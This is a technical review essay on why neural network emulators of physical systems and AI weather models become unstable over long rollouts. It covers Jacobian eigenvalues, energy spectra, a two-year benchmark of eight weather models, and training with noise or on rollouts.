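The largest eigenvalue also doesn't show that the integrated networks fail to damp short waves. Under the linear part of the true equation, a wave that repeats 100 times along the line shrinks by almost 80 percent in a single step, and shorter waves shrink even faster. The integrated networks leave all of these waves almost unchanged, since all their eigenvalues lie within a few thousandths of 1. Their growth is roughly right, but they have almost none of the damping. If they had learned the damping exactly, explicit Euler would have blown up at this step length. So the integrated models are stable partly because they failed to learn the damping, and the paper makes the same point when it attributes the eigenvalues near 1 to the smoothness of the learned rate at short wavelengths.

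The small step also affects the comparison with the direct models, because an integrated network's output, including its errors, is multiplied by 0.001 before it enters the state, while a direct network's errors enter at full size. Working backwards from the ten-step errors with the paper's formula gives a one-step error about 370 times as large for the direct MLP as for the MLP with Euler. For the FNOs, the ratio is about 230. The direct MLP's error after ten steps was 0.59, not far from the level of two unrelated states, and amplification had raised it by only about a quarter. Its quick failure is therefore weak evidence about the effect of eigenvalues, since it would have failed nearly as fast with a spectral radius of exactly 1.

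Ainslie and colleagues trained integrated models with steps of 0.05 and 0.1, and the growth rates stayed below 0.25, which supports the design. But both direct models have a step of 0.001, so a direct model with a longer step is still needed for comparison. If a direct network had the same eigenvalue of 1.049 at a step of 0.1, its growth rate would be 0.48 instead of 48.1, about twice that of the integrated model. The actual eigenvalue at that step is unknown.

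Most builders of emulators choose long steps anyway. *Deterministic and probabilistic neural surrogates of global hybrid-Vlasov simulations* (2026) trained emulators of a space plasma with steps of one, two and three seconds, and the longer steps accumulated less error even though they left less training data. It cites a similar trend for 15-day weather forecasts as the step increases from one hour to 24. A longer step means fewer new errors over the same forecast, but in an integrated model h·A is no longer sure to be small.

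### Whether direct models are unstable in general

Ainslie and colleagues write that direct-step models "generically" have eigenvalues above 1, but they tested only two such models, both on a one-dimensional equation. *On instabilities in neural network-based physics simulators* (Floryan, 2024) helps explain when this should happen. It analyses single-layer linear networks and shows how the stability of a physical system can make the learned model unstable. A system with friction soon settles into a limited set of states, so the data contain no examples of how it returns after a push in some other direction. Training therefore leaves the network's response to such a push at its random initial value, and some of these values correspond to eigenvalues above 1.

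This fits the two direct models well. Most of their eigenvalues lie near zero and a few lie above 1, much as expected from leftover random values. Their training data also came from a solver run that probably stayed near the states the system normally visits.

The theory also predicts that direct models can work if the data cover enough directions. In *A neural operator framework for data-driven discovery of stability and receptivity*, Wang, Chen and Thuerey (2026) trained networks to map one state to the next for a three-variable model of flow past a cylinder, using 100 trajectories from random starting points. At the unstable resting state, the exact step has eigenvalues 1.0038 ± 0.0502i and 0.6065. The network matched the complex pair to four decimals and gave 0.6059 for the third. On a larger system, the one-dimensional Ginzburg–Landau equation, the networks still found the leading unstable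 eigenvalue but got finer details of the Jacobian wrong. Direct prediction therefore does not make a network unstable by itself, at least in small systems with varied data, but an atmosphere with millions of variables has far more directions to cover.

Floryan's theory is less favorable to the integrated design. When the network outputs a rate, a leftover random eigenvalue causes growth whenever its real part is positive, which happens about half the time. He concludes that continuous-time models are more prone to instability. The two claims are compatible, because a step of 0.001 makes the growth per step tiny but does not remove it, so it could still ruin the forecast over a long enough run.

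*A comparative study of accuracy and rollout stability of temporal surrogate models* (Biswas, 2026) provides a cleaner comparison, using steps of 0.75 time units on a smaller version of the same equation. It compares five kinds of network with roughly equal numbers of parameters, two of which integrate a learned rate. Early in the rollout, a plain direct network and the two integrated models all had a mean squared error of 0.054. Over the full 30 time units, the direct network's error averaged 0.45, compared with 0.19 and 0.23 for the integrated models. When Biswas removed parts of one integrated model in turn, performance fell most when the model had to predict the next state instead of a change to the current one. The advantage of integration is therefore not limited to tiny steps, but the integrated models also made smaller one-step errors, so differences in amplification can't explain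 the whole advantage.

### When the eigenvalue gives the wrong answer

In the same experiments, Biswas found that the eigenvalue test would have wrongly passed a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which carries an internal memory from step to step. Its median spectral radius was below 1, yet it was among the models that amplified disturbances most in rollouts. Biswas explains that he computed the Jacobian at correct states, while the LSTM's large one-step errors soon took it to other states, where the dynamics may be expansive. His Jacobian also covered only the current input, but an LSTM can pass on errors through its memory too.

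An error's growth rate also depends on its direction, and equals the largest eigenvalue only if the error points along the corresponding eigenvector. Ainslie and colleagues compared two FNOs whose largest eigenvalues were both 1.0002 and found clearly different errors, partly because one model had smaller one-step errors and partly because its accumulated error pointed away from the fastest-growing directions. For integrated models with tiny steps, direction can change the growth per step only slightly, because J is close to the identity.

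For direct models, the formula can be far off about how fast errors grow. With an eigenvalue of 1.062, it implies that the direct FNO's error should have reached its ceiling after roughly 50 steps. It took a few hundred, presumably because only a small part of the error lay along the few unstable directions. Temporary non-normal growth could instead make errors grow faster than the eigenvalue suggests. The paper therefore says that for direct models, eigenvalues give only bounds on long-run growth.

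The Jacobian's size also makes the test hard to apply to large models. For the test equation it is a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix, but for a weather emulator it would have millions of rows. Ainslie and colleagues propose estimating the largest eigenvalue by dividing the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, by the number of variables. This gives the average eigenvalue, which is close to the largest only when all the eigenvalues are nearly equal. The shortcut works for integrated models with tiny steps, whose eigenvalues are already known to be near 1, but fails for direct models, where the test is needed more.

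### Training against amplification

If J controls how errors spread, training could penalise that spread. Ainslie and colleagues add a term to the loss that multiplies the one-step error on each training example by J and penalises the size of the result. The result is what that error would become after one further step. They also keep the ordinary one-step error in the loss.

They measured the effect by fitting the error over the first 100 steps to a power of time, tᵅ, where α = 1 is linear growth. For the FNOs, α fell from 0.956 to 0.916 with Euler, from 0.998 to 0.965 with RK4, and from 0.946 to 0.927 with a predictor–corrector method. These changes alone make the error after 100 steps 8 to 17 percent smaller. The total error fell much more, by a factor of four to nine after ten steps, so the main benefit was a smaller one-step error.

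The lower exponents are doubtful evidence of weaker amplification, although the paper interprets them that way. The FNOs' largest eigenvalues stayed about the same, and the paper estimates that J differs from the identity by only about 0.001. A difference of that size could change the error after 100 steps by about 5 percent in either direction, which is too little to explain the larger changes. A more likely cause is that successive one-step errors partly cancel, which would also explain why α was below 1 before the new term was added. Because J is nearly the identity, multiplying an error by it hardly changes the error, so the new term almost duplicates the ordinary loss. It is unclear why adding it improves accuracy so much.

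The new loss lowered the MLPs' growth rate from about 0.2 to between 0.01 and 0.02, further from the linear equation's 0.25. Several of these models still drifted into instability over the longest rollouts because their one-step errors remained large. An earlier paper, *Stabilizing Machine Learning Prediction of Dynamics* (2022), also tested a Jacobian penalty on this equation, using reservoir computers, recurrent networks in which only the output layer is trained. Every prediction became unstable when the penalty was the only regularisation. The penalty may work better on direct models with long steps, where J is far from the identity, but Ainslie and colleagues tried it only on integrated models.

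### Emulators modelled on implicit methods

A network can also copy implicit Euler, by solving

v = u + h·F(v)

for the new state v. Ainslie and colleagues do this by guessing v = u, inserting the guess on the right, and repeating until v stops changing. An eigenvalue ν of A then becomes 1/(1 − hν) in the Jacobian, where explicit Euler gives 1 + hν. The implicit version amplifies an error only if the learned rate itself makes it grow, while explicit Euler can also amplify errors that the learned rate would slowly damp.

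| Step length | Growth rate, explicit Euler | Growth rate, implicit Euler |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| 0.05 | 0.155 | 0.004 |
| 0.1 | 0.243 | 0.187 |

The implicit models also had lower error growth in rollouts at all three step lengths. However, the model with a rate of 0.004 misrepresents the local dynamics, because that rate is far too low against the paper's own reference value of 0.25 for the growth of the system's linear part. Repeated substitution also limits the approach in practice, because it is guaranteed to converge only when h·A is small, and implicit methods are most useful when h·A is large.

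*Hierarchical Implicit Neural Emulators* (Jiang, Zhang et al., 2025) uses the idea more loosely, without solving an equation. Its network receives the current state and a coarse preview of the next one, then outputs the full next state and a coarse preview of the state after that. A three-level version adds a still coarser preview one step further ahead. The input previews come from the data during training and from the network's previous output during a rollout.

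They tested it on two-dimensional turbulence with jets like those in the atmosphere, running each model for 200,000 steps from 100 starting states. A run counted as stable if its kinetic energy stayed within five standard deviations of the true average. The three-level model was stable in 93 percent of runs, compared with 38 percent for the next best, an ordinary emulator that also received the previous state. Most of the others had failed by the end. Energy alone is a lenient criterion, but the three-level model's average jets and energy at different scales also stayed close to the true ones.

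These rollouts are impressive, but they lack implicit Euler's guarantee of stability at any step length. That guarantee depends on solving for the new state at every step. The emulator instead takes the preview as part of its input, so it is still an explicit step on a larger state, and nothing keeps that step's eigenvalues below 1. Köhler doubts that even a truly implicit network would be unconditionally stable, because training is unlikely to set its weights as precisely as a derivation sets a solver's coefficients. He suggests deciding how long a forecast needs to be accurate and matching the rollout to that.

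## Energy spectra and the failures of AI weather models

The Jacobian of a full-size weather emulator is too large to compute, but anyone who can run the emulator can compute the energy spectrum of its output. The spectrum shows how much of the wind's energy belongs to large weather systems and how much to fine detail. It often gives early warning that a rollout is failing, but it has been less useful for explaining why.

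### Computing and reading a spectrum

Suppose the east–west wind along a circle of latitude is the sum of two waves, in metres per second:

u(x) = 10 cos(3x) + cos(60x)

Here x runs from 0 to 2π around the circle. The kinetic energy per kilogram of air at each point is u²/2, and a wave of amplitude A adds A²/4 to its average, so the long wave has 25 units of energy and the short one has 0.25. These two values, at wavenumbers 3 and 60, are the energy spectrum. For winds over the whole globe, software uses spherical harmonics, the equivalent of waves on a sphere. Wavenumber n corresponds to a wavelength of about 40,000/n kilometres.

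Energy in the atmosphere falls roughly as n⁻³, where n is the wavenumber, so wavenumber 100 has about a thousandth of the energy of wavenumber 10. Selz and Craig (2026) note in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* that the observed decline is gentler at scales below about 400 kilometres, close to n^(−5/3). Fine detail has so little energy that a model can lose all of it and still score well on average error.

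Researchers usually evaluate a model's spectrum by dividing it by a reference spectrum. *ArchesWeatherGen*, for example, divides the energy at each wavelength by the energy at that wavelength in ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather from observations and a physics-based model. At short wavelengths, a ratio below 1 means the forecast is blurred, and a ratio above 1 means it contains spurious detail.

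Most AI weather models produce blurred forecasts. In Selz and Craig's comparison, Google DeepMind's GenCast kept its energy down to wavelengths of about 300 kilometres, while most others began to lose energy between 1,000 and 500 kilometres. Most of these models have grid points about 25 kilometres apart, but their output was about as smooth as that of a conventional model with an 80-kilometre grid. The smoothest, the second version of NVIDIA's FourCastNet (SFNO), already had too little energy at 2,000 kilometres. *Exploring the differences in atmospheric mesoscale kinetic energy spectra* found that Huawei's Pangu-Weather also loses energy at every height tested, starting at wavelengths of about 1,000 kilometres in the lower atmosphere.

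### How errors in fine detail reach the large scales

The equations of fluid flow contain products of winds, because moving air carries its own momentum along. The product of two short waves includes a long one:

cos(60x)·cos(57x) = ½ cos(3x) + ½ cos(117x)

Two waves about 700 kilometres long therefore push on a wave with only three crests around the globe. This push is too weak if a model has too little energy in the short waves, and too strong if it has too much.

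Chattopadhyay and colleagues traced such an error through an emulator of a simplified two-layer atmosphere. The emulator's short-term forecasts were accurate, but their fine detail was wrong from the first step. During the rollout, the north–south transport of heat became far too large, momentum transport rose with it, and the average winds became physically impossible.

### Spectral bias as an explanation

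They attributed the original error to spectral bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn large-scale structure better than fine detail. Their derivation uses a network with one hidden layer and works out how strongly an error at wavenumber k changes the weights during training. For a hidden unit with input weight w, the training signal is roughly proportional to

A(k)·e^(−π|k|/(2|w|))

where A(k) is the remaining error at that wavenumber. With w = 10, the exponential is about 0.85 at k = 1 and about 0.00000015 at k = 100. A(k) is also small at high wavenumbers because the flow has so little energy there. In the two-layer system, the smallest scale has about a million times less than the largest. Once the network has learned the large scales, its weights almost stop changing.

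Chattopadhyay and colleagues called this the universal cause of instability in emulators of turbulent flow, and argued that more data, longer training or a larger network would not remove it. They expected a model with too much energy at high wavenumbers to blow up, and one with too little to produce a smooth but unphysical atmosphere. They also reported an exception in GraphCast, another Google DeepMind model, which blew up even though its spectral bias stayed constant during the rollout.

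Much of the blur has a simpler cause, which is how developers score forecasts. In the two-wave example, a forecast that omits the short wave has a mean squared error of 0.5, while one that includes it at full strength but in a random position has an average error of 1. A network trained to minimize mean squared error therefore does better by leaving out any detail whose position it can't predict. *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning*, the paper that introduced GenCast, reports that models trained this way drift towards the blurry average of all likely forecasts, especially if the training covers several steps. GenCast instead generates individual possible forecasts from random noise, and its spectrum stays close to ERA5's. So networks can produce fine detail when the training objective rewards it, although the detail may still be wrong.

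Ainslie and colleagues used their error formula to test where fine-scale error comes from. They multiplied the part of the one-step error at wavenumbers of 100 and above by the same factor they used for the whole error, and correctly predicted the fine-scale error after ten steps. Fine detail got worse because every step added new fine-scale error, not because old errors grew faster at short wavelengths.

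This is a useful correction to the 2023 account, but it covers only integrated models, in which no wave could have grown much in ten tiny steps. Evidence from weather emulators is still needed to determine whether their fine-scale errors grow faster than other errors over six-hour steps.

### Eight models over two years

The most thorough evidence comes from Lehmann, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models*. They ran eight published models for two simulated years, or 2,920 six-hour steps. The runs started on 1 January 2024, except for FuXi's, which started a year earlier because of missing data. Seven of the models have a resolution of about a quarter of a degree. The eighth, DLESyM, is much smaller and has a resolution of about one degree.

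They looked for three kinds of failure. A blow-up occurs when the highest or lowest value anywhere on Earth grows almost exponentially over a 30-day window and leaves the historical range. The reported time of a blow-up is the start of that window, so the forecast may still look usable on that day.

To detect a loss of seasonality, they compared two averages over the globe:

average of (forecast − climatology)² / average of (actual weather − climatology)²

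Climatology is the typical weather for the date. If a model is stuck in January, its forecast for July is far from typical July weather, so the ratio rises. The limit for each variable is the highest ratio that real weather reaches when it is shifted by 30 days in either direction. A forecast fails if the ratio stays above the limit for at least 15 days.

The remaining test measures energy at wavelengths below 400 kilometres. A model fails if this energy stays above the 1990–2019 maximum in ERA5 for more than 30 days. The table shows the day each failure began for air temperature two metres above the ground.

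| Model | Blow-up | Loss of seasonality | Excess small-scale energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | none | none | none |
| SFNO | none | none | none |
| DLESyM | none | none | none |
| Pangu-Weather | none | 126 | none |
| AIFS 1.1 | 268 | 516 | 226 |
| GraphCast | 370 | 156 | 37 |
| FuXi | 5 | 109 | 12 |
| FourCastNet (version 1) | 10 | 15 | 11 |

Results for other variables were less consistent. In AIFS, the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface began to blow up at the poles after 21 days but stayed realistic elsewhere. Microsoft's Aurora lost the seasonal cycle of humidity at 100 hPa, about 16 kilometres up, after 161 days. When Lehmann and colleagues repeated the runs from ten start dates, the temperature at that height also blew up in some SFNO runs, but the general ranking hardly changed.

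The spread from small scales to large is clearest in GraphCast. Excess fine-scale energy appeared in its surface temperature on day 37, the seasonal cycle failed on day 156, and the blow-up began on day 370. In its 500 hPa temperatures, the excess began at wavelengths under 400 kilometres and then spread to wavelengths between 400 and 1,000 kilometres. AIFS followed the same pattern. SFNO and DLESyM also developed excess fine-scale energy in one variable, but it stayed at small scales and did no wider damage.

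These results are evidence against spectral bias as a universal cause of blow-up. SFNO was the smoothest model in the comparison by Selz and Craig, yet it is among the most stable here. An ensemble version of AIFS was trained with an objective that discourages blur, but its surface temperatures started to blow up after about 26 days, compared with 268 for the ordinary version. The models differ in many other ways, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it does show that a better spectrum does not guarantee a more stable rollout.

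### How the models respond to noise

Lehmann and colleagues then added random noise to the starting state, as large as each variable's normal variation, and compared the result with a run without it. Both runs use the same network, so the difference between them shows only how the network passes on a change in its input.

In GraphCast, the difference between the two runs soon grew exponentially. AIFS gave mixed results. In Aurora, SFNO and Pangu-Weather, the difference levelled off, though Pangu-Weather settled into unrealistic fields. Over the first ten days, the difference typically fell while the network removed the noise, then rose as the two runs developed different weather. A stable emulator can therefore damp errors that look like noise and still amplify differences that look like weather.

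With noise ten times as strong, SFNO's two runs diverged rapidly, but Aurora's did not. Aurora also handled smooth, patterned noise, and it turned a picture of a cat into realistic weather within about 50 steps. It had not simply memorised past weather, since five runs from pure noise produced five different sequences, and the states in its rollouts were about as far from their nearest match in the training data as from their second nearest.

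GraphCast's exponential response to noise is evidence that, in at least some weather emulators, error grows through amplification as well as through the new error added at each step. However, the test used noise far larger than an ordinary one-step error, so it does not show how fast the smaller errors in a normal rollout grow.

### The clock that keeps the seasons

Aurora and AIFS receive the date as an input at every step. To test how much the models depend on it, Lehmann and colleagues started both from the weather of 1 January but gave them the date 1 June. Within days, the simulated weather switched to the June seasonal cycle. When the researchers held the date fixed throughout a run, the seasonal cycle disappeared.

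The seasons in these rollouts therefore come from the date. The software supplies the correct date at every step, and the network adjusts the weather to fit. Because the date never comes from the network's output, it cannot accumulate error. Pangu-Weather has no such input, which probably explains why it settled into an unchanging climate. A small version of Aurora trained without the date likewise stayed stable but lost its seasons.

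A realistic seasonal cycle is therefore weaker evidence of good long-term dynamics than it seems. The clock can't prevent a blow-up either, as AIFS shows.

### Which design choices matter

To find causes, Lehmann and colleagues trained small versions of Aurora and SFNO from scratch, changed one feature at a time, and ran them for four simulated years. Removing the long skip connections, which carry data directly from an earlier part of the network to a later one, hurt one-step accuracy fairly little but did serious damage over long runs. Error on held-out single steps rose by about 5 percent for SFNO and 11 percent for Aurora, but SFNO lost the seasonal cycle in surface temperature after 78 days and Aurora after 8.

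Many other features made little difference to Aurora's stability, including the kind of normalisation, the details of its attention mechanism and the number of atmospheric levels. The width of its internal representation mattered more. With half the width, the model lost the seasonal cycle in surface temperature after 67 days, while a shallower network of the original width kept it.

Earlier researchers thought SFNO was stable because it discards short waves internally. To test this, Lehmann and colleagues doubled the resolution of its internal grid in each direction, and the model still did not blow up, so the original cut-off can't be the whole reason. Training time did not explain stability either, since no saved version of either baseline model blew up at any stage of training, though the accuracy of the seasonal cycle varied. They suggest that stability may come from the architecture,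 while realism may depend on which saved version a developer selects.

### Residual targets and the length of a step

A residual model predicts the change to add to the current state, while a model with an absolute target predicts the whole next state. GraphCast and AIFS are residual models, and both blew up in the benchmark. When Lehmann and colleagues switched the small Aurora to a residual target, its surface temperature blew up after 72 days. The same switch improved SFNO's short forecasts and its seasonal cycle.

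The Aurora result may not contradict the case for integrated updates. The integrated model of Ainslie and colleagues also adds a change to the current state, but its steps are much shorter relative to the time an error takes to double. In the equation they studied, an error takes about 7 time units to double, or 7,000 steps. In the atmosphere, typical forecast errors double about every two days, or eight six-hour steps. A weather model that predicts a six-hour change also has no equivalent of their factor of 0.001 to keep its Jacobian close to the identity.

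The choice of target also affects fine-scale noise. Suppose a network doesn't respond to some short wave in its input. With an absolute target, the wave is missing from the next state, so its amplification factor is 0. With a residual target, the software adds the old state back, so the wave survives in full and the factor is 1. To remove the wave, the network has to output its exact negative, which requires an accurate copy of the input's fine detail.

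This would also explain why SFNO benefited. It has a skip connection from its input to its output, so it can copy fine detail from the input and subtract it. Aurora's skip connections lie deeper inside the network. Lehmann and colleagues also suggest SFNO's input-to-output connection as a possible reason, but no one has yet measured the factors for individual waves in these models.

Run length also matters. The small Aurora ran for 72 days, or 288 steps, long enough for errors to double about 36 times. The longest rollouts by Ainslie and colleagues, at 100,000 steps, lasted only about 14 doublings. Biswas, who found that predicting changes helped even with long steps, ran his models for just 40 steps. Predicting a change can make a model more accurate early on without making it stable over hundreds of steps. Lehmann and colleagues did not retrain GraphCast or AIFS with absolute targets, so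 the residual target is only a possible cause of those two failures.

### What a spectrum leaves out

A spectrum records how strong each wave is but not where it is, so it could be perfect even if every storm were in the wrong place. It also averages over a wide area, so a serious local fault may barely affect it. In GraphCast's surface winds, artefacts were plainly visible on maps after 250 days, but the energy test detected them only on day 636, about six months after the winds had begun to blow up.

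A model can also have an acceptable spectrum but simulate a useless climate. Pangu-Weather never exceeded the energy limit, although its seasons had vanished. Chattopadhyay and colleagues found that in ten-year runs it produced strong average winds near the equator at a height where the true average is close to zero. Individual maps looked realistic, and the fault appeared only in the averages.

Even models that pass nearly every stability test can have large regional errors. Lehmann and colleagues counted unusually cold days in the Amazon between 2021 and 2024. Of the 1,461 days in that period, 124 were unusually cold in ERA5 and 1,177 in SFNO's rollout. Aurora had a similar number of cold days to ERA5, with 127, but only 8 unusually hot days, compared with 237 in ERA5.

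The benchmark's energy test detects only excess energy, so blurred forecasts, which have too little, pass. Aurora's rollout stayed stable for two years, but *MAUSAM* (2025), an assessment of AI models during the South Asian monsoon, found that its distribution of energy across scales became unphysical after seven days. By then, its near-surface winds were too weak even at planetary scales.

GenCast has the opposite problem. Its developers reported a close match with ERA5 after both 1 and 15 days, and *MAUSAM* reports much the same, apart from some build-up of energy near the grid scale. *A spectral test of the butterfly effect and physical consistency* (Kim, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at forecasts from the whole of 2021 and found that the short-wave end of the spectrum was too flat from the first step. According to *Good Forecast, Missing Physics*, a summary of the study,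 the energy at these scales drifted upwards during the forecast, whereas it fell in physics-based models. This drift is easy to miss on the usual logarithmic plot, which spans many powers of ten.

Kim and colleagues also split the wind into a rotating part and a part that spreads outwards or converges. At scales below about 400 kilometres, the two parts had equal energy in GenCast, as they do in random noise. The detail that made the spectrum look realistic was therefore partly noise. Kim and colleagues found similar artefacts in ECMWF's AIFS ensemble.

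Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, suspect that the cause is the random numbers both models use to generate different forecasts, because these numbers are independent at every point. FourCastNet 3 uses random fields that vary smoothly in space, and its small-scale energy stayed roughly level over the forecast. This comparison is suggestive, but it uses forecasts from a single starting date and models that differ in other ways.

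Chen and colleagues interpret the loss of small-scale energy in physics-based forecasts as a transfer to larger scales, whereas *Good Forecast, Missing Physics* attributes it to dissipation. A change in the spectrum can't settle which explanation is right, because it shows how much energy each scale gained or lost but not where the energy went. Finding that out would require calculating the flow of energy between scales.

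### The missing butterfly effect

A realistic emulator should also amplify tiny differences, since the atmosphere does. Selz and Craig tested this by starting groups of five forecasts from states that differed by only a thousandth of the normal uncertainty about the current weather. In a physics-based model with a 2.5-kilometre grid, the variance of the winds across the five forecasts grew by a factor of about 100,000 in 12 hours. The differences grew mainly around rain and storms, then spread to larger scales.

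None of the six AI models reproduced the whole process. In Pangu-Weather and Aurora, the tiny differences grew no faster than large ones do, or even shrank slightly at first. If the atmosphere worked this way, forecasters could extend their range indefinitely by measuring the starting state more precisely. But the physics-based model reached a limit of about 12 to 13 days under the researchers' definition of a useful forecast.

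GraphCast, GenCast, SFNO and NeuralGCM (a hybrid of a neural network and a conventional solver) did show faster early growth of differences when they ran on graphics processors, but this had little to do with rain. It probably came from numerical error, such as rounding at the lower precision used on graphics processors. When the researchers moved SFNO and NeuralGCM to ordinary processors, the faster growth disappeared, and in GraphCast the differences became about five times smaller. Anyone who measured only the growth rate would have mistaken this numerical error for the butterfly effect.

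The weak response to tiny differences is consistent with the noise test, in which Aurora removed disturbances before its two runs diverged. The damping that seems to keep Aurora stable may also suppress small differences that the real atmosphere would amplify. Selz and Craig think the main cause is the training data, which consists of reconstructions of past weather. The errors in these reconstructions are about a thousand times larger than the tiny differences, so the networks could not learn from them what such small differences do.

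Selz and Craig see no sign that this harms everyday forecasts, whose starting errors are far larger. It matters more for research on the limits of prediction. In principle, a network could learn the effect from a long, very detailed computer simulation, in which the starting state is known exactly. They doubt this is practical, and the network would imitate the simulation rather than the real atmosphere.

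## Training emulators with noise and with their own output

Emulators normally train only on correct states, but in a rollout they run on their own output, so every state after the first is slightly wrong. Researchers call this mismatch covariate shift. Developers try to reduce it by adding noise to the training inputs or by training the network on its own output. Some newer methods reduce the error in the state during the rollout.

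### Adding noise to the input

*Learning to Simulate Complex Physics with Graph Networks* (2020) used noise to train a simulator of materials such as water and sand. The network received velocities with random noise of standard deviation 0.0003, and positions shifted to match. The noise followed a random walk, so it built up over successive time steps much as rollout errors do. The paper used noise because a network tends to make larger errors on inputs unlike its training data, so one error quickly leads to more.

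Researchers still train emulators with noise. *Differentiable Graph Neural Network Simulator for the Back-Analysis of Post-Liquefaction Residual Strength* (2026) models the flow of soil that has lost its strength. Its large model is trained with velocity noise of 0.067 metres per second, based on how much the velocities vary in the training data.

To see what the noise does, let u be a correct state, G(u) the correct next state, and z a list of independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The network N receives u + σz, where σ sets the size of the noise, but its target is still G(u). For small noise, the output is nearly linear:

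N(u + σz) ≈ N(u) + σJz

Here J is the network's Jacobian at u. The squared error is then

‖N(u) − G(u)‖² + 2σ(N(u) − G(u))·Jz + σ²‖Jz‖²

Training averages this over many random draws of z. The middle term averages to zero because z does. The average of ‖Jz‖² is the sum of the squares of all the entries of J, written ‖J‖². The average loss is therefore about

‖N(u) − G(u)‖² + σ²‖J‖²

The first part is the ordinary one-step error, and the second is a penalty on the network's response to any change in its input. Noise therefore acts on J in the recursion e(n+1) = ε(n) + J(n)·e(n). Christopher Bishop published the general result for neural networks in 1995. The derivation leaves out a term, also of order σ², that depends on the network's curvature. *Stabilizing Machine Learning Prediction of Dynamics* neglects the corresponding term on the assumption that the one-step errors average to about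 zero.

The penalty also covers temporary growth, which eigenvalues don't show. In Trefethen's matrix [0.9  1; 0  0.8], the squared entries add up to 2.45, and the largest contribution comes from the 1 in the upper right, which causes the growth.

*Stabilizing Machine Learning Prediction of Dynamics* tested training with noise on small reservoir computers that forecast the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, running each forecast for 192 Lyapunov times. Valid time in the table is the time until a forecast's error reached 20 percent of the average distance between two unrelated states. Ridge regression is a standard way to penalize large weights.

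| Training | Stable runs out of 1,000 | Median valid time (Lyapunov times) |
|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 0 | 0.05 |
| Ridge only | 565 | 0.71 |
| Ridge and Jacobian penalty | 1,000 | 2.88 |
| Ridge and noise | 1,000 | 4.24 |
| Ridge and linearised noise | 1,000 | 4.27 |

Noise worked better than the Jacobian penalty, even though the derivation makes them look equivalent. The difference probably comes from the reservoir's memory, which carries noise in one input into the outputs of several later steps, while the plain penalty covers only the next output. The linearised version in the last row replaces the random draws with a formula for the noise's effect over four steps. With only one step, it would be identical to the Jacobian penalty.

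### The price of damping

A single number is enough to show the cost. Suppose the training states have mean 0 and standard deviation s, and the true rule multiplies each of them by g. The network multiplies its input by a, which training has to choose. With noise in the input and a clean target, the average loss is

(a − g)²s² + a²σ²

and the best choice is

a = g·s²/(s² + σ²)

The table uses g = 1.01 and s = 1, so the true system slowly amplifies differences.

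| Noise σ | Amplification factor a | Growth of an old error over 100 steps | New error per step at u = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.010 | 2.70 times | 0 |
| 0.05 | 1.007 | 2.11 times | 0.0025 |
| 0.1 | 1.000 | none | 0.010 |
| 0.2 | 0.971 | shrinks to 0.05 times | 0.039 |

As the training noise increases, the network amplifies old errors less but makes a larger new error at each step. The new errors always pull the state towards the average, so they are a bias and do not cancel. At σ = 0.1, two nearby states no longer separate, although in the true system the distance between them grows 2.7-fold over 100 steps.

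Noise works in practice because it reduces amplification mostly in directions where the data hardly vary. With σ = 0.01, the formula gives a 0.01 percent reduction in the amplification factor for a direction in which the data vary by 1, and a 99 percent reduction for one in which they vary by 0.001. Floryan's analysis of leftover random eigenvalues concerned directions with very little variation, so a little noise suppresses them. The best noise level for the reservoir computers was only about 0.0002 of each variable's normal variation.

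However, the formula damps real but faint directions as well as meaningless ones. Fine detail in a turbulent flow has very little energy, so noise of equal strength at all wavelengths damps the fine detail most. This would blur the forecast and weaken the small-scale growth behind the butterfly effect.

The right amount of noise is therefore a compromise. In the reservoir experiments, the longest valid times came from settings close to the point where some runs became unstable. Stronger regularisation made stability less sensitive to the other settings but shortened the valid time.

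### Choosing the target for a noisy state

Many simulators predict a change and add it to the current state, which complicates the choice of training target when the input is noisy. Suppose an object at position 2.0 should move to 3.0, but noise shifts the input to 2.1. If the target is still a change of 1.0, the object ends up at 3.1, and the full error of 0.1 remains. Training on such targets pushes the Jacobian of the full step towards the identity, the neutral regime in which errors neither grow nor shrink.

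*Learning Mesh-Based Simulation with Graph Networks* (2020) therefore adjusts the target so that the predicted change also removes the noise. In this example the target becomes 0.9, and the object lands at 3.0. The soil simulator makes the same kind of adjustment, so both methods train the whole step to damp errors, as in the derivation above.

A third option is to use the state that would really follow the noisy one, G(u + σz). The same expansion then gives an average loss of about

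‖N(u) − G(u)‖² + σ²‖J − J_G‖²

where J_G is the Jacobian of the true rule. The penalty now falls on the difference between the network's response and the true one. In the scalar example, the best choice is a = g at any noise level, so the network keeps the true growth. This target suits chaotic systems better, but it requires a solver to compute a new next state for every noisy input. Records of past weather can't provide one, because the atmosphere never passed through the noisy state.

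### Training on rollouts

Random noise may look nothing like the errors an emulator makes. Unrolled training uses the real ones. The network starts from a correct state and runs for several steps on its own output, and the loss compares each state it reaches with the correct one. Training then adjusts the weights through the whole chain. After two steps, the error is

e(2) = J(1)ε(0) + ε(1)

The loss therefore includes the error made at each step and the amplification of the first step's error. Noise training penalises amplification in every direction, while unrolled training penalises it only in the directions of the network's own errors.

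Memory use is the main drawback of training over many steps, since the software has to keep the intermediate results of every step until it updates the weights. Chaos also limits the useful number of steps, because a target too far ahead is unpredictable and training on it favors blurred forecasts.

Researchers at the Technical University of Munich tested how many rollout steps a network must be trained on to remain stable. In their harder task, a transonic flow past an obstacle at speeds slightly below those in the training data, they ran each trained network for 200,000 steps. Training on rollouts of eight steps was enough to keep the runs stable, but training on four or fewer was not. The group also trained three networks on single steps with noise. One of them lost the vortices behind the obstacle within a few thousand steps and settled into the average flow, which is what excessive damping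 would produce.

To limit computation, they halved the number of weight updates per pass through the data when they doubled the rollout length, so every network processed the same number of states. Smaller batches (fewer examples per weight update) also improved stability, but longer rollouts did so in less training time.

Köhler describes a version called the diverted chain, which changes the target. It corresponds to a different split of the error, with u the correct state and v the state the rollout has reached:

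G(u) − N(v) = [G(u) − G(v)] + [G(v) − N(v)]

The first bracket is the growth of the old error under the true laws, which training should not try to reduce. The second is the new error that the network makes at v. Ordinary unrolled training penalises both together. The diverted chain penalises only the second, because it runs a solver for one step from each state the network reaches and uses the result as the target. Training on noisy inputs does the same if each target is the true next state of the noisy input.

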